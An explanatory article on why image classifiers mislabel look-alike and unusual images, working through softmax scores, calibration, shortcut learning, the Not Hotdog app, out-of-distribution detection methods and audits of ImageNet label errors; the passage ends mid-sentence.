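# Why Image Recognition Fails on Look-Alike Objects and Unusual Images: The Finger and the Hot Dog

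## How an image classifier chooses a label, and the kinds of mistake it makes

Image recognition is the part of computer vision in which a program names what a picture shows. Phone makers use it to sort photographs, nature apps use it to suggest a species, and security firms use it to look for weapons on camera. Nearly all current systems are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers set the weights by running labelled examples through the network. These systems score well on standard tests, but they also make mistakes that hardly any sighted adult would make. The stock illustration is a program that mistakes a finger for a hot dog. No documented incident seems to exist in which a named system made exactly this mistake, though similar ones are on record.

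The simplest image recognition system is the image classifier, which takes an image and returns one label from a list, with a score for each label. The list, called a closed label set, is fixed before the model goes into use, so the classifier cannot name anything outside it.

### From pixels to scores

A digital photograph is a list of numbers. Each pixel of a colour image has three, for red, green and blue, so an image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers. The simplest classifier computes a raw score for each label directly from these numbers. For each label, it multiplies every number by its own weight, adds up the products, and adds a fixed offset. Batra writes this in lecture slides as f(x, W) = Wx + b, where x is the column of pixel numbers, W is the table of weights with one row per label, and b is the list of offsets.

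A teaching example from Stanford (2025) uses a four-pixel picture, with the values 56, 231, 24 and 2, and three labels: cat, dog and ship. The weights for "cat" are 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0 and the offset is 1.1, so the cat score is 11.2 − 115.5 + 2.4 + 4.0 + 1.1 = −96.8. The same calculation with the weights and offsets for the other two labels gives 437.9 for "dog" and 60.75 for "ship" (the slide shows 61.95, which leaves out the ship's offset of −1.2). The classifier outputs "dog" because that label has the highest score, and no step checks whether the picture contains a dog.

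Raw pixels are a poor basis for this sum, because moving an object slightly to the left changes almost every number. Modern networks therefore put many layers of arithmetic between the pixels and the scores. AlexNet, the 2012 network that started the current wave of image recognition, is a small example. Its first layer passes 96 filters, each 11 pixels by 11, across the image, and each filter produces a large number wherever the patch beneath it matches the filter's pattern. Each of the next four layers applies filters to the previous layer's output in the same way. Pooling steps in between keep only the strongest response in each neighbourhood, which discards some information about exact position. Two more layers then combine all the results into 4,096 numbers.

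That list of 4,096 numbers is the feature vector. AlexNet's last layer works like the crude classifier, except that it takes the feature vector as input instead of the pixels and scores 1,000 labels. The feature vector is its only information about the picture, so two photographs with nearly the same feature vector get nearly the same scores, however different the things in them are. Training, rather than a person, determines what the 4,096 numbers stand for, and it rewards only the distinctions that help to separate the labels on the list.

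### From scores to shares

Raw scores can be negative or in the hundreds, which makes them awkward to read. A formula called softmax converts them into positive numbers that sum to 1. If there are n labels with raw scores z₁ to zₙ, the softmax score of label k is

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ)]

where exp(z) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power z. Taking the exponential makes every score positive, and dividing by the total turns each one into a share of it. The table works this out for three made-up raw scores. Its last column repeats the calculation after halving the raw scores, a step that matters further on.

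| Label | Raw score | exp(score) | Share | Share after halving the raw scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 3 | 20.09 | 0.844 | 0.629 |
| Dog | 1 | 2.72 | 0.114 | 0.231 |
| Ship | 0 | 1.00 | 0.042 | 0.140 |

Two properties of the formula explain much of what goes wrong later. The shares always sum to 1, so some label always comes out on top, even for a picture of something not on the list. The formula also responds only to the differences between scores. Raw scores of −7, −9 and −10 give exactly the same shares as 3, 1 and 0, even though the lower scores might mean that every label fits badly and "cat" is just the least bad. In Stanford's four-pixel example, the differences are so large that the share for "dog" falls short of 1 by about one part in 10¹⁶⁴.

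### Training, and why a high share is not a probability

Developers begin with random weights and run labelled images through the network. For each image they compute a penalty, called the loss, which is usually the negative logarithm of the share that the correct label received. The loss is 0.17 if the picture behind the table is a cat and 3.17 if it is a ship. An algorithm then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over the whole collection many times. Developers do not train on the number of wrong answers because, as MIT's textbook chapter *Object Recognition* points out, that number is not differentiable. A tiny change to a weight usually leaves it the same, so it gives the algorithm no direction to move in.

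Softmax scores lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1, as probabilities do, but the formula doesn't ensure that a score matches how often the model is right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) calls a model calibrated if the two match at every level of confidence, so that 80 out of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. The last column of the table shows what happens when all the raw scores are halved. The ranking of the labels stays the same, so over a whole test the model would give the same answers and make the same number of mistakes, yet the top softmax score drops from 0.844 to 0.629. At most one of those figures can be the chance that the answer is right, and the formula doesn't determine which, if either, it is.

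Training can push the shares away from the true rate of success. Once a network labels almost all its training images correctly, training can still reduce the loss by moving the shares for the right labels closer to 1. Guo and colleagues suggest this as one reason the large networks of their day were overconfident. A survey, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), still describes overconfidence as the usual case, but Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that several newer image classifiers were underconfident on images like those they had trained on. Their work agrees with the older literature that confidence rises relative to accuracy on unfamiliar images.

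A simple repair is temperature scaling, in which developers divide all raw scores by one number. They choose the number so that the shares match the success rate on a set of labelled images kept out of training. This works well as long as the images in use resemble that set. Hekler and colleagues found that on severely altered images it could leave the shares further from the actual success rate than before.

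### What a test can show

Developers test a classifier on labelled images it has not trained on, which they normally get by shuffling one large collection and setting part of it aside. For ImageNet, a collection of photographs with 1,000 labels that was the field's main benchmark for years, Guo and colleagues used 1.3 million images for training, 25,000 for adjustments such as the temperature, and 25,000 for the test. The main result reported is usually top-1 accuracy, the percentage of test images on which the highest-scoring label is the correct one. A confusion matrix also shows which wrong labels the classifier chose. In MIT's made-up example, 80 per cent of cat pictures are labelled "cat", 15 per cent "dog" and 5 per cent "car".

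Shuffling the images before setting some aside for testing guards against memorising, because a network that had only stored its training images would fail on the rest. But the test images then share the peculiarities of the whole collection, so a good test result can mislead.

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) illustrate the problem with a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could have separated them in at least three ways: by shape, as a person would; by the number of white pixels, because the moons were smaller; or by position. All three rules work well on test pictures from the same source, so such a test cannot show which rule the network learned, however many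 pictures it includes. The network had learned to use position, and its accuracy fell to the level of guessing when the researchers moved the stars and moons around.

Position here is a spurious cue, a feature that goes with a label in the training images but does not define the object. Real image collections contain many spurious cues, and they are rarely this easy to spot. Distribution shift is the general name for a difference between the images a model was trained on and the images it is used on. In *Is My Dataset Biased?*, Saenko gives the example of a pedestrian detector whose training pictures all show people on the sidewalk, and which could then fail on jaywalkers. Testing it on more sidewalk pictures would not reveal the problem, because the measured accuracy would apply only to people on sidewalks.

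### Classifiers, detectors and vision-language models

A classifier gives one label for the whole image. That is enough for sorting a photo album, but not for a machine that has to locate objects.

An object detector finds objects in a picture, draws a box around each and labels it. According to MIT, most detectors propose a large number of candidate boxes, run a classifier on the patch of image inside each box, and then discard duplicates. In training, boxes that overlap no labelled object go into a "background" class, and the training lowers their scores. This lets a detector report that a box contains no object, which an ordinary classifier can't do. How well this works depends on the kinds of background in the training images. If none of those images showed anything that resembles the target, the training never lowered the scores of look-alikes.

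A vision-language model takes images and text together and answers in words. Its vision encoder turns the picture into feature vectors, and its language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, uses these and the user's question to produce a reply piece by piece. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, one of two such models compared in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026), has about 7.6 billion weights in total. Vision-language models don't choose from a fixed list of labels, so the reply can be "a finger", or "a hot dog, or possibly a finger", or "the photo is too blurred to tell". But the bottleneck remains, because any detail missing from the feature vectors is also unavailable to the language model.

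If a user asks a vision-language model how sure it is, it generates a percentage in the same way as the rest of its text, so the figure alone doesn't show how likely the answer is to be right. *Edge Reliability Gap* cites earlier work in which these models stated nearly 100 per cent confidence in objects that were not in the picture. In *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, a study of questions about medical images, Byun (2026) recommends correcting these figures against measured accuracy as standard practice.

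Many systems must make a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to sound an alarm. People choose the decision threshold, which is the score above which the answer is yes. According to Google's training material for developers, a higher threshold usually means fewer false alarms but tends to mean more missed cases.

Precision is the share of alarms that are right, and recall is the share of true cases that raise an alarm. In an example from Google, a classifier examines 100 tumours, 9 of which are malignant, and flags 2, one of them correctly. Its precision is 50 per cent and its recall 11 per cent, although 91 of its 100 answers are right. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure of a system that looks for something rare.

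### Four kinds of mistake

Image classifiers make mistakes for different reasons, and a fix for one kind of mistake may not help with another. Four kinds recur in the cases that follow.

In a fine-grained error, the classifier confuses subtypes of one kind of thing. MIT's chapter uses the psychologist Eleanor Rosch's scheme, which distinguishes broad categories such as furniture, basic ones such as chair, and subordinate ones such as kitchen chair. Fine-grained recognition means telling subordinate categories apart, such as white oak and red oak, or two species of albatross. The candidates share almost all their attributes, so the right answer may depend on the lobes of a leaf or the colour of a bill, and the feature vector has to preserve that detail. Most people make these errors too, unless they have studied the subject.

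Look-alike errors confuse different kinds of thing that resemble each other in a photograph, such as a finger and a hot dog. One is a body part and the other is food, and they have little in common beyond outline and colour, so the confusion is not fine-grained in the strict sense, though people sometimes call it that. A person can easily tell the two apart by also looking at the nail, the knuckles and the rest of the hand. When a model confuses them, it is natural to suspect that its label list or its training images never required it to tell them apart.

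Distribution shift can cause mistakes even when the object doesn't resemble one from another category. The object is ordinary and its label is on the list, but the pose, lighting, background or camera differs from those in the training images. An extreme case is an out-of-distribution input, an image of a kind absent from training, which the model should decline to label. These kinds of mistake can overlap, as when a classifier trained only on foods is shown a finger, which is both an out-of-distribution input and a look-alike for a hot dog.

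Adversarial errors occur when someone slightly alters an image to make the model give a wrong label. The alteration can be too faint for a person to notice. Because someone has to search for these errors deliberately, how easy they are to produce is a poor guide to how often a system will fail by accident.

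## Hot dog detectors and the missing label for a finger

The hot dog is probably part of the stock illustration because of television. In May 2017 an episode of the HBO comedy *Silicon Valley* featured an app sold as a "Shazam for food" that could recognise only hot dogs and labelled everything else "not hot dog". In the plot, the video service Periscope buys the app to filter out pictures of penises (SFist, 2017), so the likeness between a hot dog and a body part was part of the original joke. HBO released a working version, called Not Hotdog, within hours of the broadcast.

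### How one developer built Not Hotdog

Tim Anglade built the app alone, on a laptop with one graphics processor attached, from images he had selected by hand. He wrote in *How HBO Silicon Valley built “Not Hotdog”*, a post on the forum of the deep learning course fast.ai, that he could not have built it without the course. His first prototype sent each photograph to Google's image recognition service. He replaced the service with a network that ran on the phone, which answered faster, worked offline, kept users' photographs private and cost nothing to run.

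He first tried transfer learning, which means retraining a network already trained on a large collection, here ImageNet, for a narrower task. According to O'Reilly's *“Not hotdog” vs. mission-critical AI applications for the enterprise*, he abandoned one such network, Inception, because it was too large and his training data were unbalanced, and a smaller one, SqueezeNet, because he doubted its accuracy. The final network followed Google's MobileNets design and, according to Packt Hub, had almost 4 million weights.

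MobileNets use fewer weights by splitting each filtering step in two. An ordinary layer with 512 input channels, 512 output channels and 3 × 3 filters needs 3 × 3 × 512 × 512 weights, about 2.4 million. The split version filters each channel separately and then mixes the channels, which takes 3 × 3 × 512 + 512 × 512 weights, about 267,000.

The network in the code that Anglade published on GitHub, as timanglade, computes one raw score z and outputs a single number, 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). This equals the softmax probability of a label with score z when the only other label has a score fixed at 0. "Not hot dog" therefore has no weights of its own in the last layer.

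According to O'Reilly, the training set had 150,000 images, of which 3,000 showed hot dogs. Training took 80 hours and went through the set 240 times. Anglade explained in his Hacker Noon article that he had weighted the hot dogs 49 to 1 to make up for their scarcity. Of the other 147,000 images, all but about 3,000 showed food. He included those non-food images so that the network would not report a hot dog when shown, for example, a person in red clothes. Any fingers in the training set would have been in that small group or at the edges of food photographs. Anglade trained the final model once and had no routine for feeding its mistakes back into training.

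The app did well in press tests, but these were very small. The reporter for Engadget's *The ridiculous Not Hotdog app from 'Silicon Valley' is real* (2017) had no hot dogs at home, so he tried a lighter, a squash and a bratwurst, which he angled to look like the sausage in the app. The app rejected all three. Vice (2017) got correct answers on hot dogs from an image search, a pizza, a box of frozen turkey sausages and a Billy Joel record. Neither reporter mentions trying a finger. Anglade was less impressed with the app. At the start of his article, reprinted as Machine Learning Times' *How HBO’s Silicon Valley Built “Not Hotdog” with Mobile TensorFlow* (2017), he guessed that nobody had put more engineering into recognising hot dogs, but wrote that the app "still fails in horrible and/or subtle ways".

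### A finger scored against a list without fingers

Most image classifiers of that period used ImageNet's list of 1,000 labels. The list includes "hotdog", "French loaf", "bagel", "pretzel" and "Band Aid", but not "finger" or "hand". It also has no general label for a person, only a few roles such as "scuba diver" and "groom". A classifier limited to these labels cannot correctly identify a close-up of a finger.

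Suppose such a model gives the finger a raw score of 4.0 for "hotdog", 2.5 for "French loaf" and 2.0 for "Band Aid", and scores so low for the other 997 labels that they can be ignored. The exponentials of the three scores are 54.6, 12.2 and 7.4, which add up to 74.2. Dividing each exponential by this total gives the shares in the third column below. The last column adds a "finger" label with a raw score of 6.0, whose exponential of 403.4 raises the total to 477.6.

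| Label | Raw score | Share without "finger" | Share with "finger" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotdog | 4.0 | 74% | 11% |
| French loaf | 2.5 | 16% | 3% |
| Band Aid | 2.0 | 10% | 2% |
| Finger | 6.0 | – | 84% |

The picture and the raw score for "hotdog" are the same in both columns. The 74 per cent means only that "hotdog" fits the picture better than a loaf or a plaster does, which may well be true when the picture shows a finger.

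These scores are invented, and the 6.0 depends on the earlier layers keeping the details that distinguish a finger from a hot dog. To add a label, a developer has to collect pictures of fingers and train at least a new row of weights on them. If the earlier layers discard the nail and knuckles and keep only a pinkish cylinder, the new row cannot separate fingers from hot dogs, and the developer has to retrain those layers as well.

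Google's engineers ran into the milder form of the problem when they built Emoji Scavenger Hunt, a game in which players point a phone at an object that matches an emoji. The ready-made MobileNet model recognised golden retrievers but had no label for "dog" (TensorFlow, 2018). The team retrained it with an added layer that mapped its outputs to the labels the game needed, including "hand".

An object without a label can still appear in the training pictures. ImageNet contains plenty of fingers, and a network can learn to use them as evidence for something else. Willison's *When data is messy* retells the story of a network that identified the tench, a fish, mainly from pixels showing fingers on a green background, because most of its tench photographs showed anglers holding up their catch. The network had learned to detect fingers because they helped to predict "tench". The feature vector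 in such a network carries information about fingers, so adding a label for them might take few extra pictures.

COCO, a dataset commonly used to train object detectors, gives a model better options for a finger. Its 80 labels include "hot dog" and "person" but not "hand" or "finger". A detector trained on it can mark a hand as part of a person or draw no box. How it handles a single finger filling the frame is less clear, because most people in COCO appear with much more of their bodies in view.

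### A hobbyist's classifier and 150 look-alikes

Press tests of three or four objects can't show how often a hot dog detector fails on look-alikes, but a later hobby project gives a rough measurement. Spencer's *Not Hotdog* describes a classifier that runs in a web browser on images shrunk to 96 by 96 pixels. It has 136,416 weights, about a thirtieth as many as Anglade's network. Spencer trained it to imitate a larger network, then rounded its weights to 8-bit numbers to save space. Much better models are possible, but he published more about its errors than most companies do about theirs.

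Spencer's hot dog detector was right 94.8 per cent of the time on an ordinary test of 3,415 images. It was right 81.3 per cent of the time on 150 images from classes he had kept out of training, most of them look-alikes. Spencer calls this second set adversarial, although nobody had altered the pictures. He reports that a program that always answered "not a hot dog" would score 92.6 per cent on the first test and 90.7 per cent on the second, where it would beat the trained model.

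The counts can be calculated from the rates Spencer gives. If "no" is the right answer for 90.7 per cent of the 150 images, 136 are not hot dogs and 14 are. Recall is 0.214, so the model found 3 of the 14. Precision is 0.150, so it labelled 20 images as hot dogs, and 17 of those labels were wrong. It therefore classified 119 of the other images correctly, along with the 3 hot dogs. That makes 122 correct answers, or 81.3 per cent of 150, which matches the sum of his results for each class. The same steps give the counts for the ordinary test.

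| | Ordinary test | Look-alike test |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 3,415 | 150 |
| True hot dogs | 253 | 14 |
| Hot dogs found | 154 | 3 |
| False alarms | 79 | 17 |
| Total errors by the model | 178 | 28 |
| Errors by always answering "no" | 253 | 14 |

In the class results, the only classes that add up to 14 are twelve chili dogs and two pictures labelled as hot dogs "in the wild". The model found three of the chili dogs and neither of the others. It mistook 9 of 40 hot dog buns, 6 of 40 bratwursts and 2 of 10 corn dogs for hot dogs, but none of the 40 dachshunds or the 6 sausage rolls. It made more errors on buns than on bratwursts, which suggests that it relies partly on the bun, though the numbers are too small to be sure. Even this tiny model would get a single bratwurst right about 85 per cent of the time, so Engadget's test is limited evidence.

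Accuracy misleads here because it depends on the share of hot dogs in the test. If half the ordinary test had been hot dogs and the model had behaved the same way, its accuracy would have been about 79 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for always answering "no". The model's accuracy would have been lower than it was on the actual test, but much further above that of always answering "no". Spencer recommends F1 instead, which is 2PR / (P + R) for precision P and recall R. The model's F1 falls from 0.634 on the ordinary test to 0.176 on the look-alikes, and a program that always answers "no" gets 0. F1 still depends on the share of hot dogs in the test, because precision does.

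The share of non-hot-dogs mistaken for hot dogs rises fivefold, from 2.5 per cent (79 of 3,162) on the ordinary test to 12.5 per cent (17 of 136) on the look-alikes. This share doesn't depend on how many hot dogs are in the test. The fall in recall, from 61 per cent to 21, is less certain. The look-alike test has only 14 hot dogs, so the true recall on it could be anywhere from about 5 to 50 per cent.

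### What a "not hot dog" class can learn

Adding a "not hot dog" answer to a classifier gives every picture a correct answer, which a closed label set doesn't, but it is hard to train a network to use that answer well. Hot dogs have something in common, whereas pizzas, lighters and fingers share only the fact that they aren't hot dogs. The network learns a boundary between the hot dogs in its training set and the particular other things in that set. It labels every picture on one side of the boundary "hot dog", however far the picture lies from every real hot dog it has seen. A finger can end up on that side because no training picture moved the boundary to exclude it.

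The training loss makes this worse. For a picture without a hot dog, the loss is −log(1 − p), where p is the probability the network gives to "hot dog". The slope of this loss with respect to the raw score is exactly p, and the larger the slope, the more the picture changes the weights. A pizza with p = 0.01 has a slope of 0.01, and a bratwurst with p = 0.9 has a slope of 0.9, as much as 90 such pizzas together. Once a network handles the easy cases, another hundred thousand of them teach it very little. The 147,000 negatives in Anglade's set may therefore have shaped the app's behaviour at the boundary less than you would expect from their number.

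Hard negatives are pictures without hot dogs that the network still scores too high, so training on them still changes its weights. A developer can collect some by guessing, searching for pictures of bratwursts, candles, carrots and fingers. A more systematic method uses the model's own mistakes. The developer trains a first version, runs it on a large pool of pictures believed to contain no hot dogs, adds the highest-scoring ones to the training set as "not hot dog", and trains again, sometimes repeating this several times. Somebody has to check the highest-scoring pictures by eye before they are added, because they often include real hot dogs that everyone had missed, and training on those as negatives would teach the network to reject hot dogs.

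The method finds only what is in the pool, and a pool of restaurant photographs will contain plenty of sausages but few close-ups of thumbs. It can also lower recall, since a boundary tight enough to exclude bratwursts may exclude chili dogs too. If Spencer trained a new version on his pictures of bratwursts and buns, a good result on them would no longer show how the model handles unfamiliar look-alikes, and he would need to find new ones to test it. He also reports a more basic problem, a shortage of hot dog pictures with clear licences, which limited the project throughout.

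### Teaching a classifier to decline

Since nobody can collect every possible negative, researchers have also worked on detecting out-of-distribution inputs, so that a classifier can leave them unlabelled. The system computes a score for each picture and gives no label if the score falls below a threshold. Developers often set the threshold so that 95 per cent of familiar pictures pass, then count how many unfamiliar ones also pass. Another common measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen familiar picture scores higher than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one, which is 50 per cent if the system is guessing.

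In 2016, Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed the standard baseline, which uses the highest softmax score. They found that networks tend to give lower top scores to unfamiliar pictures and to pictures they get wrong. The finger in the table has a top score of 0.74, so a system would label it a hot dog with a threshold of 0.7 but leave it unlabeled with a threshold of 0.8.

Because softmax ignores the overall level of the raw scores, a real hot dog with 12.0, 10.5 and 10.0 gets the same shares as the finger with 4.0, 2.5 and 2.0. In *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020), Weitang Liu and colleagues use that level instead:

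S = log[exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ)]

The energy is the negative of S. S is 4.3 for the finger and 12.3 for the hot dog, so a threshold of 8 would separate them. Liu and colleagues tested the energy score on a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures with ten labels. They reported that it cut the share of unfamiliar pictures that got through by about 18 percentage points on average, compared with the softmax baseline.

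Look-alikes are the hardest case for both methods. Each computes its score from the network's raw scores, so if a finger's feature vector is close to a hot dog's, no threshold can separate the two. A threshold strict enough to reject fingers will also reject some odd-looking hot dogs. A texture or a page of handwriting is much easier to reject because it usually gets a low raw score for every label.

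Hendrycks and other colleagues built a test for the worst of these cases, ImageNet-O, in *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2021). They took pictures of things outside ImageNet's 1,000 labels and kept those to which a standard network, ResNet-50, had confidently given one of the 1,000 anyway. On the 2,000 pictures that remained, the softmax baseline did little better than chance, even with a network other than ResNet-50, so the failure is unlikely to be just a quirk of that network. The result is weak evidence of how often a classifier in use would be fooled, because the researchers had deliberately thrown out the pictures that ResNet-50 handled well.

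A fairer comparison comes from OpenOOD v1.5 (Jingyang Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark that tests unfamiliar objects similar to ImageNet's own separately from more distant pictures. With a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the softmax baseline reached an AUROC of about 76 per cent on the similar objects and 85 per cent on the distant pictures. The energy score raised the second figure to about 89 per cent and left the first unchanged. ASH, a method that removes most of the values in the feature vector before scoring, reached about 96 per cent on the distant pictures but only 78 per cent on the similar objects. Test collections also need checking, because Julian Bitterwolf, Maximilian Müller and Matthias Hein (2023) found that in some popular ones more than half of the supposedly unfamiliar pictures showed an object on ImageNet's list, so a system lost marks for labelling them correctly.

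A more recent approach adds labels using CLIP, a model OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP turns pictures and phrases into comparable feature vectors, so a developer can add a label by typing it, without new training pictures. Xue Jiang and colleagues (2024) added thousands of words far in meaning from ImageNet's labels. If a picture matches the added words better than the original labels, their system treats it as unfamiliar. They reported an average AUROC of about 94 per cent on four collections of plants, scenes and textures, which are mostly distant from ImageNet's categories. For a finger, the method depends on whether the added words include something close to "finger", and on whether CLIP matches the photograph more closely to that word than to "hot dog".

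## The mistakes that remain on ImageNet

ImageNet-1k, the part of ImageNet that researchers have used since 2012 to compare image classifiers, has no label for "finger". The best classifiers now match its labels on about nine photographs in ten. Some of the mismatches are real mistakes, but in many the classifier is right and the photograph's label is wrong or incomplete. Finding the remaining mistakes therefore requires checking the labels as well as the models.

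### One label for each photograph

The collection came out of an annual competition, described in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). The organisers took 1,000 categories from the full ImageNet, which by 2014 held about 14 million photographs in 21,841 categories. The 2012 edition has 1,431,167 photographs with one label each, and researchers usually report accuracy on the 50,000 in its validation set.

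ImageNet's categories come from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns in a hierarchy. Some are very broad, such as "bakery", which includes any cake or bun without its own label. Others are as narrow as a single dog breed. *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) counts 410 animal labels, 118 of them dog breeds, and 590 labels for inanimate objects. The organisers made sure that no category sat above another in WordNet, but some overlap anyway. "Tusker" means any animal with tusks, so it covers most African elephants, which also have their own label. "Sunglass" and "sunglasses" are separate labels for the same thing.

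The organisers searched the web for each category's name and asked crowd workers whether each result showed that category. The workers did not choose between competing labels, so a photograph could keep a plausible label even when another fit better. One photograph labelled "quill" shows a feather boa. Another, labelled "picket fence", shows a groom and a woman in a gown standing in front of the fence, and a classifier that answers "gown" is marked wrong.

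### New labels for old photographs

Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, tried to correct the labels in ImageNet's validation set. They took candidate labels from the predictions of six models and kept the original label wherever all the models agreed with it, which left 24,889 photographs to check. For each of these, five crowd workers looked at up to eight candidate labels side by side and judged which were present. A statistical method then gave more weight to the more reliable workers. This produced 57,553 labels for 46,837 photographs. The researchers discarded the other 3,163 photographs, which had no accepted label. Their measure, ReaL accuracy, counts an answer as right if it matches any accepted label.

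The original labels, scored as if they were a model's predictions, reached a ReaL accuracy of 90.02 per cent. Two models of the time, Noisy Student and BiT-L, did slightly better, at about 90.5 per cent. Among the weaker half of the models, each extra point of accuracy on the original labels came with 0.86 points of ReaL accuracy, but among the stronger half it came with only 0.51.

Beyer and colleagues traced part of the difference to labelling habits that the models had picked up. Most photographs labelled "desktop computer" also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. A model that named one of the correct objects at random would match the original label about 30 per cent of the time, but the two best models tested on this category matched it 71 per cent of the time. A tendency to name the main object is unlikely to fully explain this. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) found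 that in nearly a third of photographs with several objects, the label was not the one people picked as the main object, yet models still guessed the label far more often than they would have by choosing among the objects at random.

### The dough and bagel audit

More labels don't show how serious the remaining errors are, so *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) reviewed every error of one top model by hand. The model, ViT-3B, had about 3 billion weights and matched 89.5 per cent of the original labels. Vasudevan's team tested it on 20,000 validation photographs for which Shankar's team had already listed every label they accepted. It scored 96.3 per cent and made 676 apparent errors.

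Five of the researchers formed a panel, discussed any case they disagreed on, and voted. Some cases required research. For example, the model had labelled a yellow car a taxi, although only the colour suggested it. The panel recognised a bridge in the background, worked out the city, searched for its taxis and found the same car with the same style of licence plate. The paper's title refers to a photograph of an unbaked bagel, which was labelled "dough" but which the model called a bagel.

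In 298 of the 676 cases (44 per cent), the panel decided that the model's answer was correct or unclear, or that the original label was wrong. That left 378 errors and raised the model's accuracy to 97.9 per cent.

| Kind of error | Number | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained | 242 | 64% | A wall clock taken for a sundial |
| Fine-grained, with an object not on the list | 54 | 14% | A chinchilla taken for a hamster |
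| Spurious cue | 52 | 14% | "Desktop computer" for a desk with a monitor and mouse but no computer |
| Unusual example of its category | 30 | 8% | A stove taken for a hamper |

The chinchilla has no label on the list, so it is the closest example here to a finger shown to a hot dog classifier. The photograph's actual label was "syringe".

The panel called an error major if a person who understood the categories would find it obviously wrong, as when the model mistook pieces of dough for a jigsaw puzzle. Confusing two similar breeds of white dog, the kuvasz and the Great Pyrenees, was a minor error. The model made 155 major errors, or about one for every 130 photographs.

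For some of these mistakes, Vasudevan and colleagues looked up the training photographs whose feature vectors were closest to that of the misread picture. One picture showed a hammer standing upright outdoors, which the model labelled "shovel". The picture's ten nearest neighbours were all shovels standing upright outdoors. No other hammer in the validation set was upright or outdoors, so the model had probably learned to associate the setting with shovels.

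The errors were spread across many pairs of labels. Most of these pairs were confused only once or twice, and the two most common were confused five times each. One of those two was the American chameleon and the green lizard. Collecting more photographs for a few labels would therefore remove few errors.

The researchers also chose 68 photographs on which at least three of four strong models made major errors, and proposed them as a test that future models should get entirely right. CoCa, a Google model fine-tuned on ImageNet, got 42 right. Most older networks, going back to AlexNet, got between 10 and 25, about as many as some of the much stronger models used to pick the photographs, so the test partly reflects the particular errors of those four models.

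### Sorting the errors of 962 models

A panel can't review hundreds of models, so Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, wrote a program to sort the errors. It first accepts answers that are right because two labels overlap or the picture shows several objects. It then tries to assign each remaining error to a category, starting with the mildest. An error is fine-grained if the answer and a correct label fall in the same one of 161 groups, which the researchers drew up based on what an untrained person might confuse. The program next checks for objects missing from the label list, unusual examples and pairs of labels that often appear together. It classifies any error that fits none of these categories as a "model failure".

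Across 962 models, fine-grained confusions made up as much as 88 per cent of errors on living things, but at most 50 per cent of errors on manufactured objects. As accuracy rose, model failures made up a smaller share of all errors. For manufactured objects, this share fell about three times as fast as before once a model passed roughly 80 per cent accuracy on the original labels. More accurate models therefore seem to make fewer and milder errors. Success on unusual examples, however, was not strongly linked to overall accuracy.

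The program's answers only roughly match the panel's. It left 62 of ViT-3B's 378 errors unexplained and agreed with the panel on 231 of the other 316, or 73 per cent. For spurious cues it agreed on only 7 of 52, so its estimate that such cues cause up to 15 per cent of the best models' errors on manufactured objects is rather shaky. Vasudevan and colleagues had found no statistical evidence that stronger models solve the major errors first, but they compared only a few models, all of them strong. A real trend across 962 models of very different quality can fail to show up in such a small group.

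### People against machines

The claim that machines beat people at recognising images goes back to ImageNet. Russakovsky and colleagues had two annotators label test photographs under the competition's rule, which allowed five guesses per picture. One missed the label 5.1 per cent of the time and the other 12.0 per cent. In early 2015 Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft reported an error of 4.94 per cent for a network, and people began to talk of superhuman vision. The network had beaten one person by 0.16 percentage points. The five-guess rule also helped classifiers that couldn't make fine distinctions. ImageNet-1k has five labels for turtles, so a classifier that recognises a turtle but can't tell which kind it is can still get the answer right by naming all five.

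Shankar and colleagues ran a more careful comparison, which gave each participant one guess and accepted any correct label. Five of the researchers trained for about two months, wrote a 400-page guide to the labels and asked a dog competition judge about hard cases. They labelled the same 1,000 validation photographs and scored between 91.9 and 97.3 per cent, while the best model scored 95.5. On a newer test set, ImageNetV2, their scores stayed within a point, while every model lost 5 to 8 points.

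Vasudevan and colleagues later corrected the labels and rescored the best of the five people against their two models. The second model, Greedy Soups, averages the weights of several fine-tuned networks.

| | All labels | Living things | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best person | 97.4% | 95.4% | 99.0% |
| ViT-3B | 97.8% | 97.4% | 98.1% |
| Greedy Soups | 98.6% | 98.4% | 98.8% |

By 2022 the models were ahead of people overall, and their lead came entirely from living things. People struggled with terriers, monkeys and insects. On objects, the best person was ahead of Greedy Soups by 0.2 percentage points, or about one picture out of some 590. All five people mislabelled only four of the 1,000 photographs, and ViT-3B got all four right, but it also mislabelled pictures that all five people got right.

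Most people have never learned to tell a kuvasz from a Great Pyrenees and would score far below these volunteers. A high score on ImageNet-1k therefore reflects a good deal of knowledge about dogs, and a model can achieve one while still mistaking a hammer that anyone else would recognize for a shovel.

### Where accuracy stands, and what another point would mean

Top scores seem to have moved little since 2022, when CoCa matched 91.0 per cent of the original labels. The most thorough recent check of those labels is *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), from the Czech Technical University in Prague. Seven trained annotators relabelled the whole validation set, drew boxes round the objects and rewrote the definitions of misleading categories. About 12 per cent of the original labels were wrong, including those on the 3.8 per cent of photographs that showed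 none of ImageNet's categories. A third of the photographs needed more than one label.

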